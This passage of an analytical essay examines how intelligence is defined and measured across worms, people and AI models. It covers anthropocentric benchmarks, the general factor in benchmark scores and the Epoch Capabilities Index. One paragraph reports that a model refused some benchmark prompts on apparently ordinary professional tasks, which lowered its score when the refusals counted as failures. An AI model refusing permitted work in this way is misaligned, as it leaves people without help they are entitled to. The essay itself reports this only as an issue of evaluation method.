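| 138,026 | 10 | 2.4 × 10³⁷ years | 38 |
| 2,700 | 10 | 1.9 × 10²⁰ years | 21 |
| 132 | 10 | 11 million years | 8 |
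| 2,700 | 3 | 112 years | 3 |
| 132 | 3 | 4.7 days | −0.9 |

The first row includes all the annotated gene sequences and shows why Chis-Ciure and Levin call their choice conservative, since there would be no reason to start with the 2,700 in a search without information about barium. The figure of 132 comes from a later preprint from Levin's laboratory, *Transcriptional Profiling of Planarian Regeneration Habituating to Physiological Stressor* (Kapsetaki, Landsberger and Levin, 2026), which compared adapted worms with untreated ones and found that 132 genes differed. It examined whole worms, whereas the earlier study examined heads, so 132 is not simply a correction of 2,700. But Kapsetaki, Landsberger and Levin also note that the earlier study did not separate the effects of barium from those of regrowing any head. Blind search would outperform the worm in the last row, but nobody knows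 how many genes must change.

The calculation also assumes that only one set of ten genes works and that a partly correct set gives no benefit. In a real cell, a change that slightly reduces the damage may help the cell survive, so even a crude search could find a solution step by step. Kapsetaki and colleagues found that ten of their twelve adapted worms had similar patterns of gene activity and the other two shared a second pattern, though they caution that two worms are too few to establish a separate solution. This suggests that worms use few solutions, but it does not show how many others would have worked.

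Kapsetaki and colleagues suggest that the response "may be intrinsically encoded", which could also explain the similarity among the worms. Worms kept alone reached much the same state as worms kept in groups of 30. If planarians already have a general response to disturbed ion levels, evolution did much of the searching beforehand, and the worm mostly retrieved an answer. K measures only how quickly the system reaches the goal, so it can't be used to distinguish retrieving an answer from working one out.

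### Evolution as an intelligent process

Arjonilla and Kobayashi (2019), in *The Anthropocentrism of Intelligence*, argue that evolution should count as intelligent. They claim that unquestioned assumptions about intelligence create a bias towards humans, which prevents a general theory covering people, machines and anything else that behaves intelligently. Evolution has produced eyes, wings and immune systems, which would count as excellent solutions if an engineer had designed them. Excluding evolution because it has no brain would assume that intelligence requires one, which is the point in dispute.

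Search efficiency appears to support them. Suppose a genome has 100 switches, each with one correct setting, and each correct switch helps the organism. A random walk through the settings would need about 10³⁰ steps to get them all right. A process that flips one switch at a time and keeps only the changes that help would need about 450. Its K is 27, higher than the worm's 21. This process is the simplest form of evolution by mutation and selection, and it involves no foresight or model of the problem.

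That result can also serve as an objection, since sceptics warn that a word loses its meaning when it covers too much. A term that applies equally to evolution, cells and people seems to explain little about any of them. When we call a person intelligent, we expect that she can foresee some consequences of a plan and accept a temporary loss for a later gain. Evolution usually can't do this, because natural selection tends to remove a variant that does worse now, even if its descendants would have done better. If we call both intelligent, we can no longer infer these abilities from the word.

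Temperature applies to both soup and stars, so breadth alone does not discredit a concept. But a broad concept of intelligence would have to support general laws, as temperature does. Chis-Ciure and Levin agree that success in prediction and discovery should decide whether the broad concept is justified, and they cite work on similarities between learning and evolution that has informed machine learning. That work supports comparing the two processes, but no known law connects a system's K with what else it can do, so applying K this broadly is not yet justified in the way it is for temperature.

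### Block's lookup table

The best argument for examining how a system works, and not only what it achieves, is in the philosopher Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). Block imagines a machine that can hold a sensible conversation of limited length on any subject. Its programmers have stored every sensible conversation of that length. Each time someone types a remark, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with the whole exchange so far and prints the next line.

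The machine's replies are as good as those of an intelligent person, but it only looks them up. Block concludes that it has no more intelligence than a toaster, and that any intelligence in the conversation belongs to the programmers. If he is right, two systems can behave identically even though only one is intelligent, so no definition based purely on behaviour can be correct.

Nobody could build such a machine. If a person could make any of 1,000 remarks at each of ten turns, the table would need about 10³⁰ replies. Block answers that this doesn't matter, because he is asking what "intelligence" means, and a meaning should cover imaginary cases as well as real ones. The table would still count as intelligent under Legg and Hutter's measure, and also under search efficiency, since a table that goes straight to the right answer has a very high K. In practice, though, a table of any feasible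 size will fail when the situation is new, so testing a system on situations that its makers could not have prepared for gives good evidence of how it works internally.

Block's argument supports a requirement about processing, but not one about neurons. Someone could build a small lookup table out of living neurons, and it would be no more intelligent than one on paper. His objection would not apply to a silicon chip that worked out its replies from general principles. Block suggests that his machine lacks a certain richness of information processing, but he does not insist that the processing resemble ours.

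Adams's demand for representations is a requirement of this kind too, and a cell or a computer could in principle meet it. Chis-Ciure and Levin also think the mechanism matters. Their formula applies to any material, but they say ion channels and electrical circuits make efficient search possible in a living body.

A requirement about processing may still be anthropocentric if it accepts only the human way of solving a problem. For example, a rule that an intelligent system must consider one option at a time would exclude the slime mould because it occupies every passage of the maze at once. That rule would need a justification as much as a rule that requires neurons.

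## Human tests and human goals as the yardstick for machines

Many researchers test AI systems with questions written for people, though few require the systems to have neurons. *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research* (Ibrahim and Cheng, 2025) analysed hundreds of thousands of research articles and identified five assumptions that treat large language models (LLMs) as if they were people. One is that researchers should evaluate LLMs on benchmarks designed for humans.

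The charge of anthropocentrism covers tasks, goals and scales. All three are human in the bar exam, which GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 language model, was reported to have passed. The exam sets tasks that human lawyers do, rewards what a human legal system needs from lawyers, and has a pass mark that reflects what examiners expect of law graduates. This is reasonable for an exam that admits people to a profession, but it becomes a problem when someone treats the result as a measure of the machine's intelligence.

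### Raven's matrices outside the human population

A test that works very well for one kind of subject can be worthless for another. Burden (2024), in *Evaluating AI Evaluation*, describes this as a lack of external validity, the extent to which a study's conclusions hold outside its original setting. Suppose psychologists have shown that a written test measures human intelligence very well. A dog would score zero on it, partly because dogs can't read, but dogs clearly have some intelligence.

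Raven's progressive matrices can mislead in the opposite direction. Each puzzle shows a three-by-three grid of symbols with one missing, and the test-taker must find the symbol that completes the pattern. For example, the shapes might gain a side from left to right and get darker from top to bottom, so the bottom right corner needs the darkest shape with the most sides. Psychologists use these puzzles to measure fluid intelligence, the ability to deal with new problems. Yet since the 1990s, computer models have solved them better than most people. Burden notes that much of the intelligence involved was human, because the designers had to translate the puzzles by hand into a form that suited the computer.

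Matrix puzzle scores are used to measure fluid intelligence because people who are good at the puzzles also tend to be good at other unfamiliar problems. Burden argues that this correlation probably depends on the cognitive architecture and evolutionary history that all people share. A program written to solve matrices shares neither, so it might solve every puzzle and be useless at everything else.

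Matrix puzzles would still be a valid test for AI systems if researchers found that scores on them predicted how well many different systems handled other new problems. Researchers would need to test this on machines, because the evidence from people doesn't carry over.

Scales of difficulty raise a similar problem. Item response theory, a standard method in psychological testing, estimates ability as the level of difficulty at which someone routinely succeeds. A question normally counts as difficult if many people get it wrong. Burden objects that this doesn't allow for a subject that finds different things difficult. A machine might instantly multiply six-digit numbers, which few people can do in their heads, but fail to see which of two cups is fuller, which almost anyone can do. It would succeed at the top of the scale and fail at the bottom, so no single level would describe its ability.

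Animal researchers deal with such differences by redesigning the test. Newborn chicks imprint on an object and follow it. To find out whether they understand that hidden objects still exist, Chiandetti and Vallortigara let chicks imprint on a plastic cylinder and then hid it. AI systems don't imprint, so an experimenter using the same design would have to give them another reason to follow the cylinder.

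### Misleading failures and misleading successes

Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, identify two errors in judging language models by human standards. Both depend on the difference between performance, which is how well a system does on a task, and competence, which is its capacity to do well under ideal conditions. A student can perform well without competence by cheating, or perform badly despite competence because of panic. Millière and Rathkopf think that researchers are quick to suspect language models of performing well without competence, but rarely consider that a competent model might perform badly.

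The first error, which they call auxiliary oversight, is to assume that a failure always shows a lack of competence, when some side condition may have caused it. In 2022 Yair Lakretz and colleagues tested whether people and language models could match a verb to a distant subject in nested sentences, such as "The keys that the man near the cabinets holds are rusty". People did better than the models. Andrew Lampinen then pointed out that the people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had received only the sentences. When he added a few examples to the models' prompts, they did as well as people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than people had faced.

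Too little computation can also hide what a model can do. Jonas Geiping and colleagues built a model that can repeat its internal calculations as many times as the user wants before it answers. One test sentence described someone who put glow sticks in jars and "had to get larger jars because the ___ were too big". After a few repetitions, the model ranked "jars" above the correct answer, "glow sticks". After more repetitions, it ranked "glow sticks" higher.

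In both cases researchers changed the side condition and the failure disappeared, which is good evidence that the model had the competence. A dispute about analogies is harder to settle. Taylor Webb and colleagues found that language models matched or beat the average person on puzzles such as "if ABC becomes ABE, what does MNO become?" Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell then rearranged the alphabet, and the models did worse. Webb and colleagues replied that the new version required counting positions in the alphabet, which the models did poorly without extra tools. Millière and Rathkopf find this explanation plausible. But applying a familiar relation to an unfamiliar alphabet is also a reasonable test of general analogical ability, and people have to count positions too. Any machine could be defended by naming a new side condition after every failure, so this explanation needs its own test,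 such as helping the models only with the counting.

The second error is mechanistic chauvinism, which consists in dismissing a success because the machine did not achieve it in the human way. Millière and Rathkopf illustrate it with an imaginary model that adds numbers by an unfamiliar but general method. Neel Nanda and colleagues provided a real case in 2022. They trained a small neural network to add on a clock with 113 hours, where 100 + 50 makes 37, and showed it about 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. A person would add the numbers and subtract 113 if necessary. The network learned to treat each number as an angle and to combine the angles with trigonometric identities such as

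cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b

The network then got nearly all the other pairs right. Anyone who insists that real addition means adding the way people do would have to say this network could not add.

Earlier in its training, the network resembled Ned Block's lookup table because it had memorized the pairs it was shown, and it failed on the rest. It later became competent, as its success on new pairs showed, but no more human. Millière and Rathkopf likewise define competence by how general and flexible a system's computations are. The experiment supports their definition only for a very small task, since a method that works for 12,769 sums may be useless for anything else.

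### A well-educated adult as the standard

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI with roughly the range of human abilities. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) observes that AI researchers have debated general intelligence mostly without using research on human intelligence testing. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) draws on that research to define AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as those of a well-educated adult.

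Hendrycks and colleagues use the Cattell–Horn–Carroll model to make their definition of general intelligence measurable. Psychologists developed this model from more than a century of research into which human test scores tend to rise and fall together. It divides general intelligence into broad abilities, and each of these into narrower ones. The researchers adapt it into ten components worth 10% each, so a system that reaches the standard in all of them scores 100%.

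| Component | Examples of what it covers | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, history | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | Understanding a document, finding typing errors | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic, geometry, calculus | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Deduction, finding a rule, planning a trip | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | Holding a list in mind and reordering it | 2% | 4% |
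| Long-term memory storage | Recalling yesterday's conversation | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Listing uses of a pencil, not inventing facts | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | Describing a picture, solving a maze | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | Recognizing speech, keeping a beat | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | Reading speed, reaction time, using a mouse | 3% | 3% |
| Total | | 27% | 57% |

Newer systems have since overtaken both models, so the totals do not show how current systems would score. The separate scores are more informative. GPT-5 had nearly all the general knowledge the standard requires but could not store anything new for later, a combination that Hendrycks and colleagues compare to amnesia. A test of knowledge alone would not have shown this memory deficit.

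The breadth of the definition also protects it from the problem with Raven's matrices, because a program that could solve only matrices would score at most the 4% available for finding rules. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) adds that the components come from an existing theory, so nobody can drop one after seeing a system's results without openly revising the definition.

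Still, Burden's objection applies to the model as a whole. The components describe how human scores vary together, and machine abilities may group differently. The definition also caps scores at the level of a human adult, so a system that knows ten times as much as any person gets no more than 10% for knowledge. An ability that people lack, such as sensing electrical fields, earns nothing. The definition deliberately leaves out touch and physical skill, and the paper acknowledges that its examples are in English and not culturally neutral.

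Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, criticizes the equal weights. A system that scored 90% on speed and nothing on memory storage would get nine points from the two, and Reynolds doubts that a system unable to retain anything new could be generally intelligent. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) notes that the total is an arithmetic mean, so strength in one component can make up for complete failure in another. Hendrycks and colleagues concede that other weights could be reasonable and that a total of 90% could hide a crippling lack of memory, and they say evaluators should report the separate scores as well.

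Evaluators also have considerable discretion. The psychological theory is older than the dispute over AI, but *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* points out that people chose how to adapt the tests to machines, how to weight them and how to certify a result. The definition leaves open whether a system passes if it can do a task only when someone prompts it. Hendrycks and colleagues let people grade systems themselves and accept that different graders may reach different totals.

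Hendrycks and colleagues' treatment of memory may involve mechanistic chauvinism. A language model without lasting memory can keep an entire codebase in its context window, the text it can consult while answering, and can check facts with a search engine. They call such workarounds "capability contortions" that create an illusion of generality. They fairly criticize how well long contexts work in practice, since these are expensive and don't scale to tasks that need weeks of accumulated information. But they also say that search cannot replace the "holistic, integrated memory" that genuine learning requires, which comes closer to demanding that machines remember the way humans do. If a system with a searchable archive reliably remembered a client's wishes for years, it would be hard to justify giving it zero for memory.

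### The values in a definition

Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024) argue in *Unsocial Intelligence* that a definition of AGI always depends on what somebody finds valuable. They call intelligence a thick concept, meaning one that both describes and evaluates. Health is another, because when we call someone healthy we describe the state of their body and also judge it to be good. Similarly, anyone who defines intelligence must decide which behaviour is worth counting.

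OpenAI's charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at "most economically valuable work". Unpaid care for a relative may not count under that definition. Mustafa Suleyman and Michael Bhaskar proposed testing whether an AI can turn $100,000 into $1 million within several months. Steve Wozniak's coffee test requires a machine to enter an average American home and make coffee, so it tests physical skills that Hendrycks and colleagues exclude. A program that was extremely good at trading shares could pass Suleyman and Bhaskar's test but fail Wozniak's.

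Some definitions start with a more neutral aim, as *Levels of AGI* (2023) by Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues does in trying to give researchers a common language for comparing systems. But the paper still makes choices about what matters. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues point out that it rejects economic value as the only standard and leaves out physical tasks without explaining why.

A human standard also reflects some people's abilities more than others'. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues cite critics who argue that standardized intelligence tests are unfair to disabled people because they ignore what those people can do with support from others. One sample question from Hendrycks and colleagues is about contrapposto, a pose used in ancient Greek and Roman sculpture. An expert navigator who had never been to school probably couldn't answer it.

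Blili-Hamelin and colleagues accept that a definition can contain values, but they object to presenting those values as technical matters. They also want the public to have a say in choices that large companies now make. This is a good reason to state the values openly, but whether a robot can make coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen is still a fact, whoever chose the test. If a definition is meant to predict effects on employment, that purpose justifies building it around jobs, so it isn't anthropocentric in the objectionable sense.

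### Chollet's defence of a human scope

François Chollet gives a more general justification in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He argues from the no-free-lunch theorems that nobody can measure intelligence over all possible problems without favouring some of them. Every measure therefore needs a defined range of tasks, or scope. Chollet chooses tasks relevant to humans because he thinks they are the only scope researchers can specify and check.

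Within this scope, Chollet defines intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency, which is how well a system turns its prior knowledge and experience into skill at new tasks. He does not equate intelligence with skill itself, because developers can raise a program's skill by giving it more training data or built-in knowledge. The measure considers how far each task goes beyond what the system has already met, and how much prior knowledge and experience the system needed to become skilled. It then averages the results over the scope. If two programs start with the same knowledge and reach the same standard at a new board game, one after 50 games and the other after five million, the first is more intelligent. The formula uses Kolmogorov complexity, so nobody can calculate it exactly.

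This definition penalizes a lookup table because its stored answers count as prior knowledge. It also requires the tester to know what each system started with. In Chollet's own puzzles, the solver works out a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids. The puzzles are meant to require only basic knowledge that people acquire very early, such as knowledge of objects, small numbers and simple shapes. This makes comparisons between people and machines fairer, but the shared starting point is still human knowledge.

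The claim that human tasks are the only usable scope is too strong. Biologists can specify what a bird needs to remember to survive the winter and test whether the bird remembers it. Legg and Veness specified a scope without human tasks by generating random programs to serve as test environments, and they could check the scores. But they could not make sense of many of these environments, so it is hard to say what a high score in them means. Chollet's argument is stronger for machines than for animals, because a bird's way of life supplies tasks that matter to it, whereas most machines have only the tasks that people give them.

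Carnap's criterion of similarity is another reason to keep human cases. People learned to use the word "intelligent" mainly by applying it to other people, and a definition that ignored all those uses might define something else. Critics of human tests also rely on the ordinary concept of intelligence. Burden, for example, rejects the dog's score of zero because dogs clearly have some intelligence, a judgement that doesn't come from a formal measure.

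Similarity does not require a human scale, however. The concept of temperature began with what felt hot or cold to human skin. Thermometers were useful partly because their readings mostly agreed with those feelings, but they also corrected those feelings, for instance by showing that a metal spoon and a wooden one in the same room have the same temperature. Millière and Rathkopf recommend treating intelligence similarly, using human abilities as a guide to what to look for first and revising the concepts as researchers learn how machines work.

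### Prediction and benefit

Chen proposes a definition meant to apply equally to people and machines, that intelligence is "the ability to predict the future accurately and to benefit from that prediction". He calls this the Extended Predictive Hypothesis. He includes benefit because a weather-forecasting system would count as intelligent if prediction alone were enough. In one of his examples, two people foresee a good olive harvest with equal accuracy. One uses less olive oil until prices fall. The other reserves olive presses cheaply and makes a fortune by renting them out at harvest time. The second person benefits more, and so is more intelligent by Chen's definition.

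Chen distinguishes two kinds of prediction. Spontaneous prediction, such as planning a route or forming a hypothesis, needs no outside trigger. Reactive prediction is a quick response to an event, such as an approaching truck. He calls the ability to benefit "gainability" and divides it into thinking of possible actions and judging how good each resulting state would be. He suggests testing these abilities in simulated worlds that give people and machines the same information. For example, a laundry robot would predict when to hang clothes outside and when to bring them in, and the tester would measure how wet the clothes were at the end.

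The weak point in Chen's definition is the word "benefit", which he admits is partly subjective. If an animal licks its wound, an observer who thinks licking helps will call the behaviour intelligent, and one who thinks it causes infection will not. Chen replies that the ordinary concept of intelligence is partly subjective too. That may be true, but it gives up much of the neutrality he wanted. In the laundry test, dry clothes benefit the owner, not the robot. The definition therefore still relies on a human goal, the tester's idea of a benefit, which is what critics object to in other definitions.

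Chen concludes that AI agents now in wide business use are not intelligent, because they lack spontaneous prediction or gainability. This conclusion does not follow easily from his definition. He mentions that chess programs assign values to positions. These programs also predict the results of possible moves and choose moves that improve their position. The benefit need not go to the machine, since Chen also counts actions that benefit something the agent values more than itself. He supports his conclusion by saying that people often see current AI agents as lacking intelligence, which makes human opinion part of the standard again.

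### Judging by persistence

In *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?*, Klotz (2026) asks how human intelligence would look by a standard that humans did not design to suit themselves. He is judging the value of general intelligence, not defining it. People usually measure a species' success by technology, culture and control of the environment, all of which general intelligence produces. Klotz prefers persistence, meaning how long a lineage lasts, because it applies to every organism, whether or not it can think.

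Humans do poorly by this standard. *Homo sapiens* has existed for about 300,000 years, horseshoe crabs for more than 450 million, and cyanobacteria for at least 2.7 billion. Klotz also cites a finding that mammals with larger brains face a greater risk of extinction because they have longer pregnancies and smaller litters. Small bodies and varied diets were among the traits that helped species survive the mass extinction that killed the large dinosaurs, but large brains were not. Humans have also created new threats to their own survival, such as nuclear weapons.

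The comparison with horseshoe crabs is uneven because it compares humans, a single species, with a group of related genera. Mammals as a group have existed for around 200 million years. The age of a living species also shows only how long it has lasted so far, as Klotz recognizes when he says the human experiment is at an early stage. And the oldest lineages are a selected sample, since most of the brainless species that once lived alongside them are extinct. The evidence supports his narrower claim that a lineage can last a very long time without general intelligence, but it is weaker support for his suggestion that intelligence may reduce a species' chances of surviving in the long run.

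Persistence would fail as a definition of intelligence because rocks outlast nearly everything alive. Restricting the definition to organisms would still rank cyanobacteria above people, which is far from the ordinary meaning of intelligence.

Measuring by persistence also requires a human choice. Klotz lists geographic range, biomass, diversity of species and ecological impact as alternatives, and says that choosing among such measures involves values. Plants come first by biomass, cyanobacteria are near the top for persistence, and humans come first for immediate ecological impact. These rankings differ only in which facts a person chooses to count.

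## Whether capabilities add up to a single number

When someone combines AI systems' test results in several areas, such as programming, law and navigation, into one score, the ranking of the systems can change with the measure, as Klotz's ranking of species did.

| System | Programming | Law | Navigation | Average with equal weights | Average with 60% on programming, 20% on each other test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
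| A | 90 | 60 | 40 | 63.3 | 74 |
| B | 70 | 70 | 60 | 66.7 | 68 |
| C | 65 | 55 | 35 | 51.7 | 57 |

System C scores lowest on all three tests, so it comes last whatever the weights. The order of A and B depends on the weights. B leads if the tests count equally, but A leads if programming counts for 60%. If law and navigation share the remaining weight equally, A overtakes B once programming's weight passes three sevenths, about 43%. Someone who has only the scores has no reason to prefer a weight of 40% to one of 50%.

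A choice of scale can act as a hidden weight. If examiners marked programming out of 200 instead of 100 and added up the marks, A would beat B by 280 to 270, and C would still be last.

Ranking two systems by a single number is easiest to justify when one does at least as well as the other on every test, but this becomes rarer as the number of tests grows. If the systems were evenly matched and each test were an independent coin toss, one of them would win every test a quarter of the time with three tests, but only about once in 500 times with ten.

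In practice, a model's results in different fields are not independent, and one model sometimes comes first in all of them. In July 2026 Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, published six new indices for fields such as law, medicine and engineering, adding to its existing ones for coding and for agentic work, where a model carries out a task in many steps. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 dominates new industry benchmarks at a steep premium* reports that Claude Fable 5 came first on all eight, so it would also come first on any weighted average. Below the top few models, the order varied considerably between fields.

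Even this sweep depended on how evaluators treated refusals. Fable 5 refused some prompts, and an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered them instead. According to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, Fable 5 stayed at or near the top when evaluators counted the substitute answers, but dropped significantly when they marked refusals as failures. Each index is also an average, so a model can lead it while trailing on individual tests. The Decoder reports in *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5* that Fable 5 scored lower than OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro on CritPt, a physics benchmark.

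### The general factor in people

People who do well on a vocabulary test also tend to do well at arithmetic and matrix puzzles. Psychologists have found positive correlations between nearly all mental tests, and Spearman proposed a general factor to explain this pattern.

Factor analysis looks for a small number of dimensions that could produce the observed correlations. In the simplest version, a person's score on test *i*, in standard deviations from the average, is

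xᵢ = λᵢg + eᵢ

Here g is the person's position on the general factor, and eᵢ covers luck and whatever is specific to that test. The loading λᵢ is the correlation between the test and the factor. If the specific parts are unrelated, the correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings.

The analysis estimates the loadings from the correlations. Suppose vocabulary correlates with arithmetic at 0.72 and with puzzles at 0.63, while arithmetic and puzzles correlate at 0.56. Loadings of 0.9 for vocabulary, 0.8 for arithmetic and 0.7 for puzzles reproduce all three figures. The square of each loading is the share of that test's variance that the factor accounts for, here 81%, 64% and 49%, or 65% on average. With only three tests, some set of loadings will usually fit. Ten tests are more informative, because ten loadings must reproduce 45 correlations. In large sets of human tests,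 the general factor typically accounts for 40% to 50% of the variance.

The result describes how people differ, and several mechanisms could produce it. In 1916 the psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed that a general factor can appear without any general ability. Suppose the mind has 100 small, unrelated abilities, and each test draws on a random 60 of them. Any two tests will share about 36 abilities, so their scores will correlate at about 36/60 = 0.6. Factor analysis will then find a general factor that accounts for about 60% of the variance, even though none of the 100 abilities is general.

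A single general ability could also exist without factor analysis detecting it. If everyone had the same amount of it, it would cause no differences in scores, even if each person used it on every test.

Burden argues that "reification", treating an abstract concept as a concrete thing, isn't always a mistake. Gravity and an object's centre of mass are abstract too, but physicists have good reasons to use them. He thinks such a concept needs a shared meaning and evidence that the tests measure it, including evidence that it predicts later results. By this standard, the general factor can be useful for studying people even if nobody knows what causes it. The case for using it in animals is weaker, and Burden cites reviews that disagree on whether animals have a general factor.

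### One factor in benchmark scores

Researchers have looked for a similar factor in language models by treating each model as a test-taker. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) reviews two early studies, by Ryan Burnell and colleagues (2023) and by David Ilić and Gilles Gignac (2024). A third analysis appears in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026).

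| Study | Models | Tests | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | Three correlated factors, the largest with 33% of the shared variance |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | A general factor with 65.6% of the variance, plus a factor for knowledge, reading and writing |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | One factor with 75% of the variance |

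Burnell and colleagues named their factors comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. Comprehension correlated with the other two at 0.43 and 0.51, so models that were better at comprehension also tended to be better at language modelling and reasoning. In the 2026 analysis, a standard check that compares the data with random numbers supported only one factor, and every benchmark had a loading above 0.76 on that factor.

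The 75% is well above the usual figure for people. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* interprets it as strong evidence of a general capability, but also as a sign that many benchmarks measure the same thing. The data can't separate these two explanations. The researchers chose ten benchmarks widely accepted as measures of a language model's intelligence, each with results for more than 100 models. Adding other kinds of tests, such as controlling a robot, might well have lowered the figure.

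The correlations may also reflect how companies build models. Larger models tend to do better at most things. Burnell and colleagues' comprehension factor had a correlation of 0.70 with the logarithm of a model's number of parameters (the values that training adjusts), so size could account for about half of the differences in comprehension. It could account for 25% of the differences in Ilić and Gignac's general factor. Size leaves much of the variation unexplained, and some of its apparent effect may come from the larger amounts of data that companies use to train larger models.

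Release date could produce a strong factor without any common ability. Suppose ten benchmarks test unrelated skills, developers improve all ten skills every year, and release date accounts for three quarters of the variance in each. Any two benchmarks will then correlate at 0.75, and factor analysis will find one factor that explains 75% of the variance, as in the 2026 analysis. But among models released in the same month, the correlation will be zero. To rule out this explanation, researchers would need to repeat the analysis on models of similar age and size.

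Benchmark scores will correlate across models if some developers have more or better data of every kind, or if they train on material that resembles many popular benchmarks. Training data that every model shares cannot cause a correlation by itself, because it does not make the models differ. Shared origins also make a sample of models less informative than it looks, since fifty adapted versions of one base model are much weaker evidence than fifty models that different teams built separately.

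If size, date and data explain most of the factor, a single number can summarize the models well, but only while developers keep improving all capabilities together. A model trained only for mathematics might not fit this pattern.

In *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025), the research institute Epoch AI removed general capability from models' benchmark scores and found a second, smaller pattern, which it named after Anthropic's Claude models. Models with a lot of "Claudiness" are good at agentic tasks but weaker at vision and mathematics. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* cites this as evidence that benchmark scores have more than one dimension, and gives each test-taker four abilities instead of one. The case for several dimensions is stronger when the test-takers include people. Some benchmarks are trivial for people and hard for models, so no single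 level of difficulty fits both. The general factor in language models therefore doesn't justify placing models and people on one scale.

### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

Epoch AI also publishes the best-known attempt to summarize models in one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It combines results from 41 benchmarks. Epoch AI assumes that a model's expected score on a benchmark follows an S-shaped curve:

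score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the slope, which sets how steeply scores rise with capability. On a benchmark with a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.2, a model with a capability of 140 should score 12%, one at 150 should score 50%, and one at 160 should score 88%. Epoch estimates the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together by finding the values that best fit the results. The units are arbitrary, so Epoch fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

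This method can compare models that never took the same test, as long as other models' scores link the tests they did take. For simplicity, let every benchmark have a slope of 0.2.

1. An old model scores 50% on an easy benchmark and 12% on a medium one, so the medium benchmark's difficulty is 10 points above the old model's capability.
2. A newer model scores 88% on the medium benchmark, which puts it 10 points above that benchmark and 20 above the old model.
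3. The newer model scores 12% on a hard benchmark, so that benchmark is 30 points above the old model.
4. The newest model takes only the hard benchmark and scores 50%. It is therefore 30 points above the old model.

In practice Epoch requires at least four results for each model. Linking benchmarks is useful because models reach the top of most benchmarks within one to three years, after which those benchmarks no longer distinguish the best models.

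The index doesn't test whether capability has only one dimension. Columbia Public Health's *Item Response Theory* explains that this family of methods assumes the trait and the test items lie on a continuum. The formula would produce a number for every model even if the benchmarks measured two unrelated abilities, though the curves would then fit badly. Epoch warns that highly specialized models may score low on the index despite being very capable in their own field.

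The size of the intervals is also partly a convention. Epoch calls its scale linear, meaning that a rise from 100 to 110 should in theory be as impressive as a rise from 140 to 150. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* denies that any measure of AI capability has equal intervals in the way that degrees Celsius do. The objection is sound, because one could transform the index so that every 10 points became a doubling, change the formula to match, and predict exactly the same benchmark scores. The leading models' steady rise of 14 points a year since September 2024 would then become growth by a factor of 2.6 a year, though the models would still rank in the same order. Ratios mean even less, since the zero point is arbitrary. GPT-5 scores 150 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130, but this doesn't mean GPT-5 is 15% more capable.

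### Large gaps and small ones

The index is most convincing over long periods. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, an index of 125.8. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, from September 2026, has an index of 166 or 167, depending on which of Epoch's tables is used. No reasonable choice of benchmarks would reverse a lead of about 40 points.

Comparisons between the best models at any one time are much less reliable. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, puts Astra at 166 overall and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 164. Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics, but Fable 5.1 leads by 167 to 164 on the software engineering benchmarks. The overall ranking would therefore mislead someone choosing a model to write software.

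A two-point lead is also small compared with the uncertainty in the index. Epoch's 90% confidence interval for OpenAI's o3, a 2025 model, is about three points wide, and the interval for Google's Gemini 3 Pro is nearly seven.

In July 2026, two general indices ranked the same three models in opposite orders. On the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combined nine tests, Claude Opus 5 had 61 points, Claude Fable 5 had 60 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had 59. The Decoder reports that on Epoch's index, GPT-5.6 Sol came first, followed by Fable 5 with 161 and Opus 5 with 159. The indices combine different tests in different ways, so they can disagree without either being wrong.

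The ranking of models can also change when an index's publisher revises it. At its launch on 3 September, GPT-6 Astra scored 61.2 on the Artificial Analysis index, and Fable 5.1 scored 65.7. Artificial Analysis (2026) soon revised the index, and the two models then tied at 53. By November, Astra scored about 57. None of these changes required Astra itself to get better or worse.

### Astra's uneven results

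OpenAI launched Astra as the "world's most intelligent" model, but the company's own results did not support such a simple ranking. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports scores of 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of advanced mathematics problems, and 100% on ExploitBench, which tests the ability to exploit software weaknesses. noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, a commentary on the launch, reproduces some less favorable results from OpenAI's table. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions from many academic fields, Astra scored 57.2% with tools, below Fable 5.1's 65.0% and the scores of two older Claude models.

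Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench but 39.0% on a version rebuilt with vulnerabilities from the previous three months. The newer problems may be harder, or earlier training may have made the older ones easier. Either way, the score recorded for the same ability would depend heavily on which version was used.

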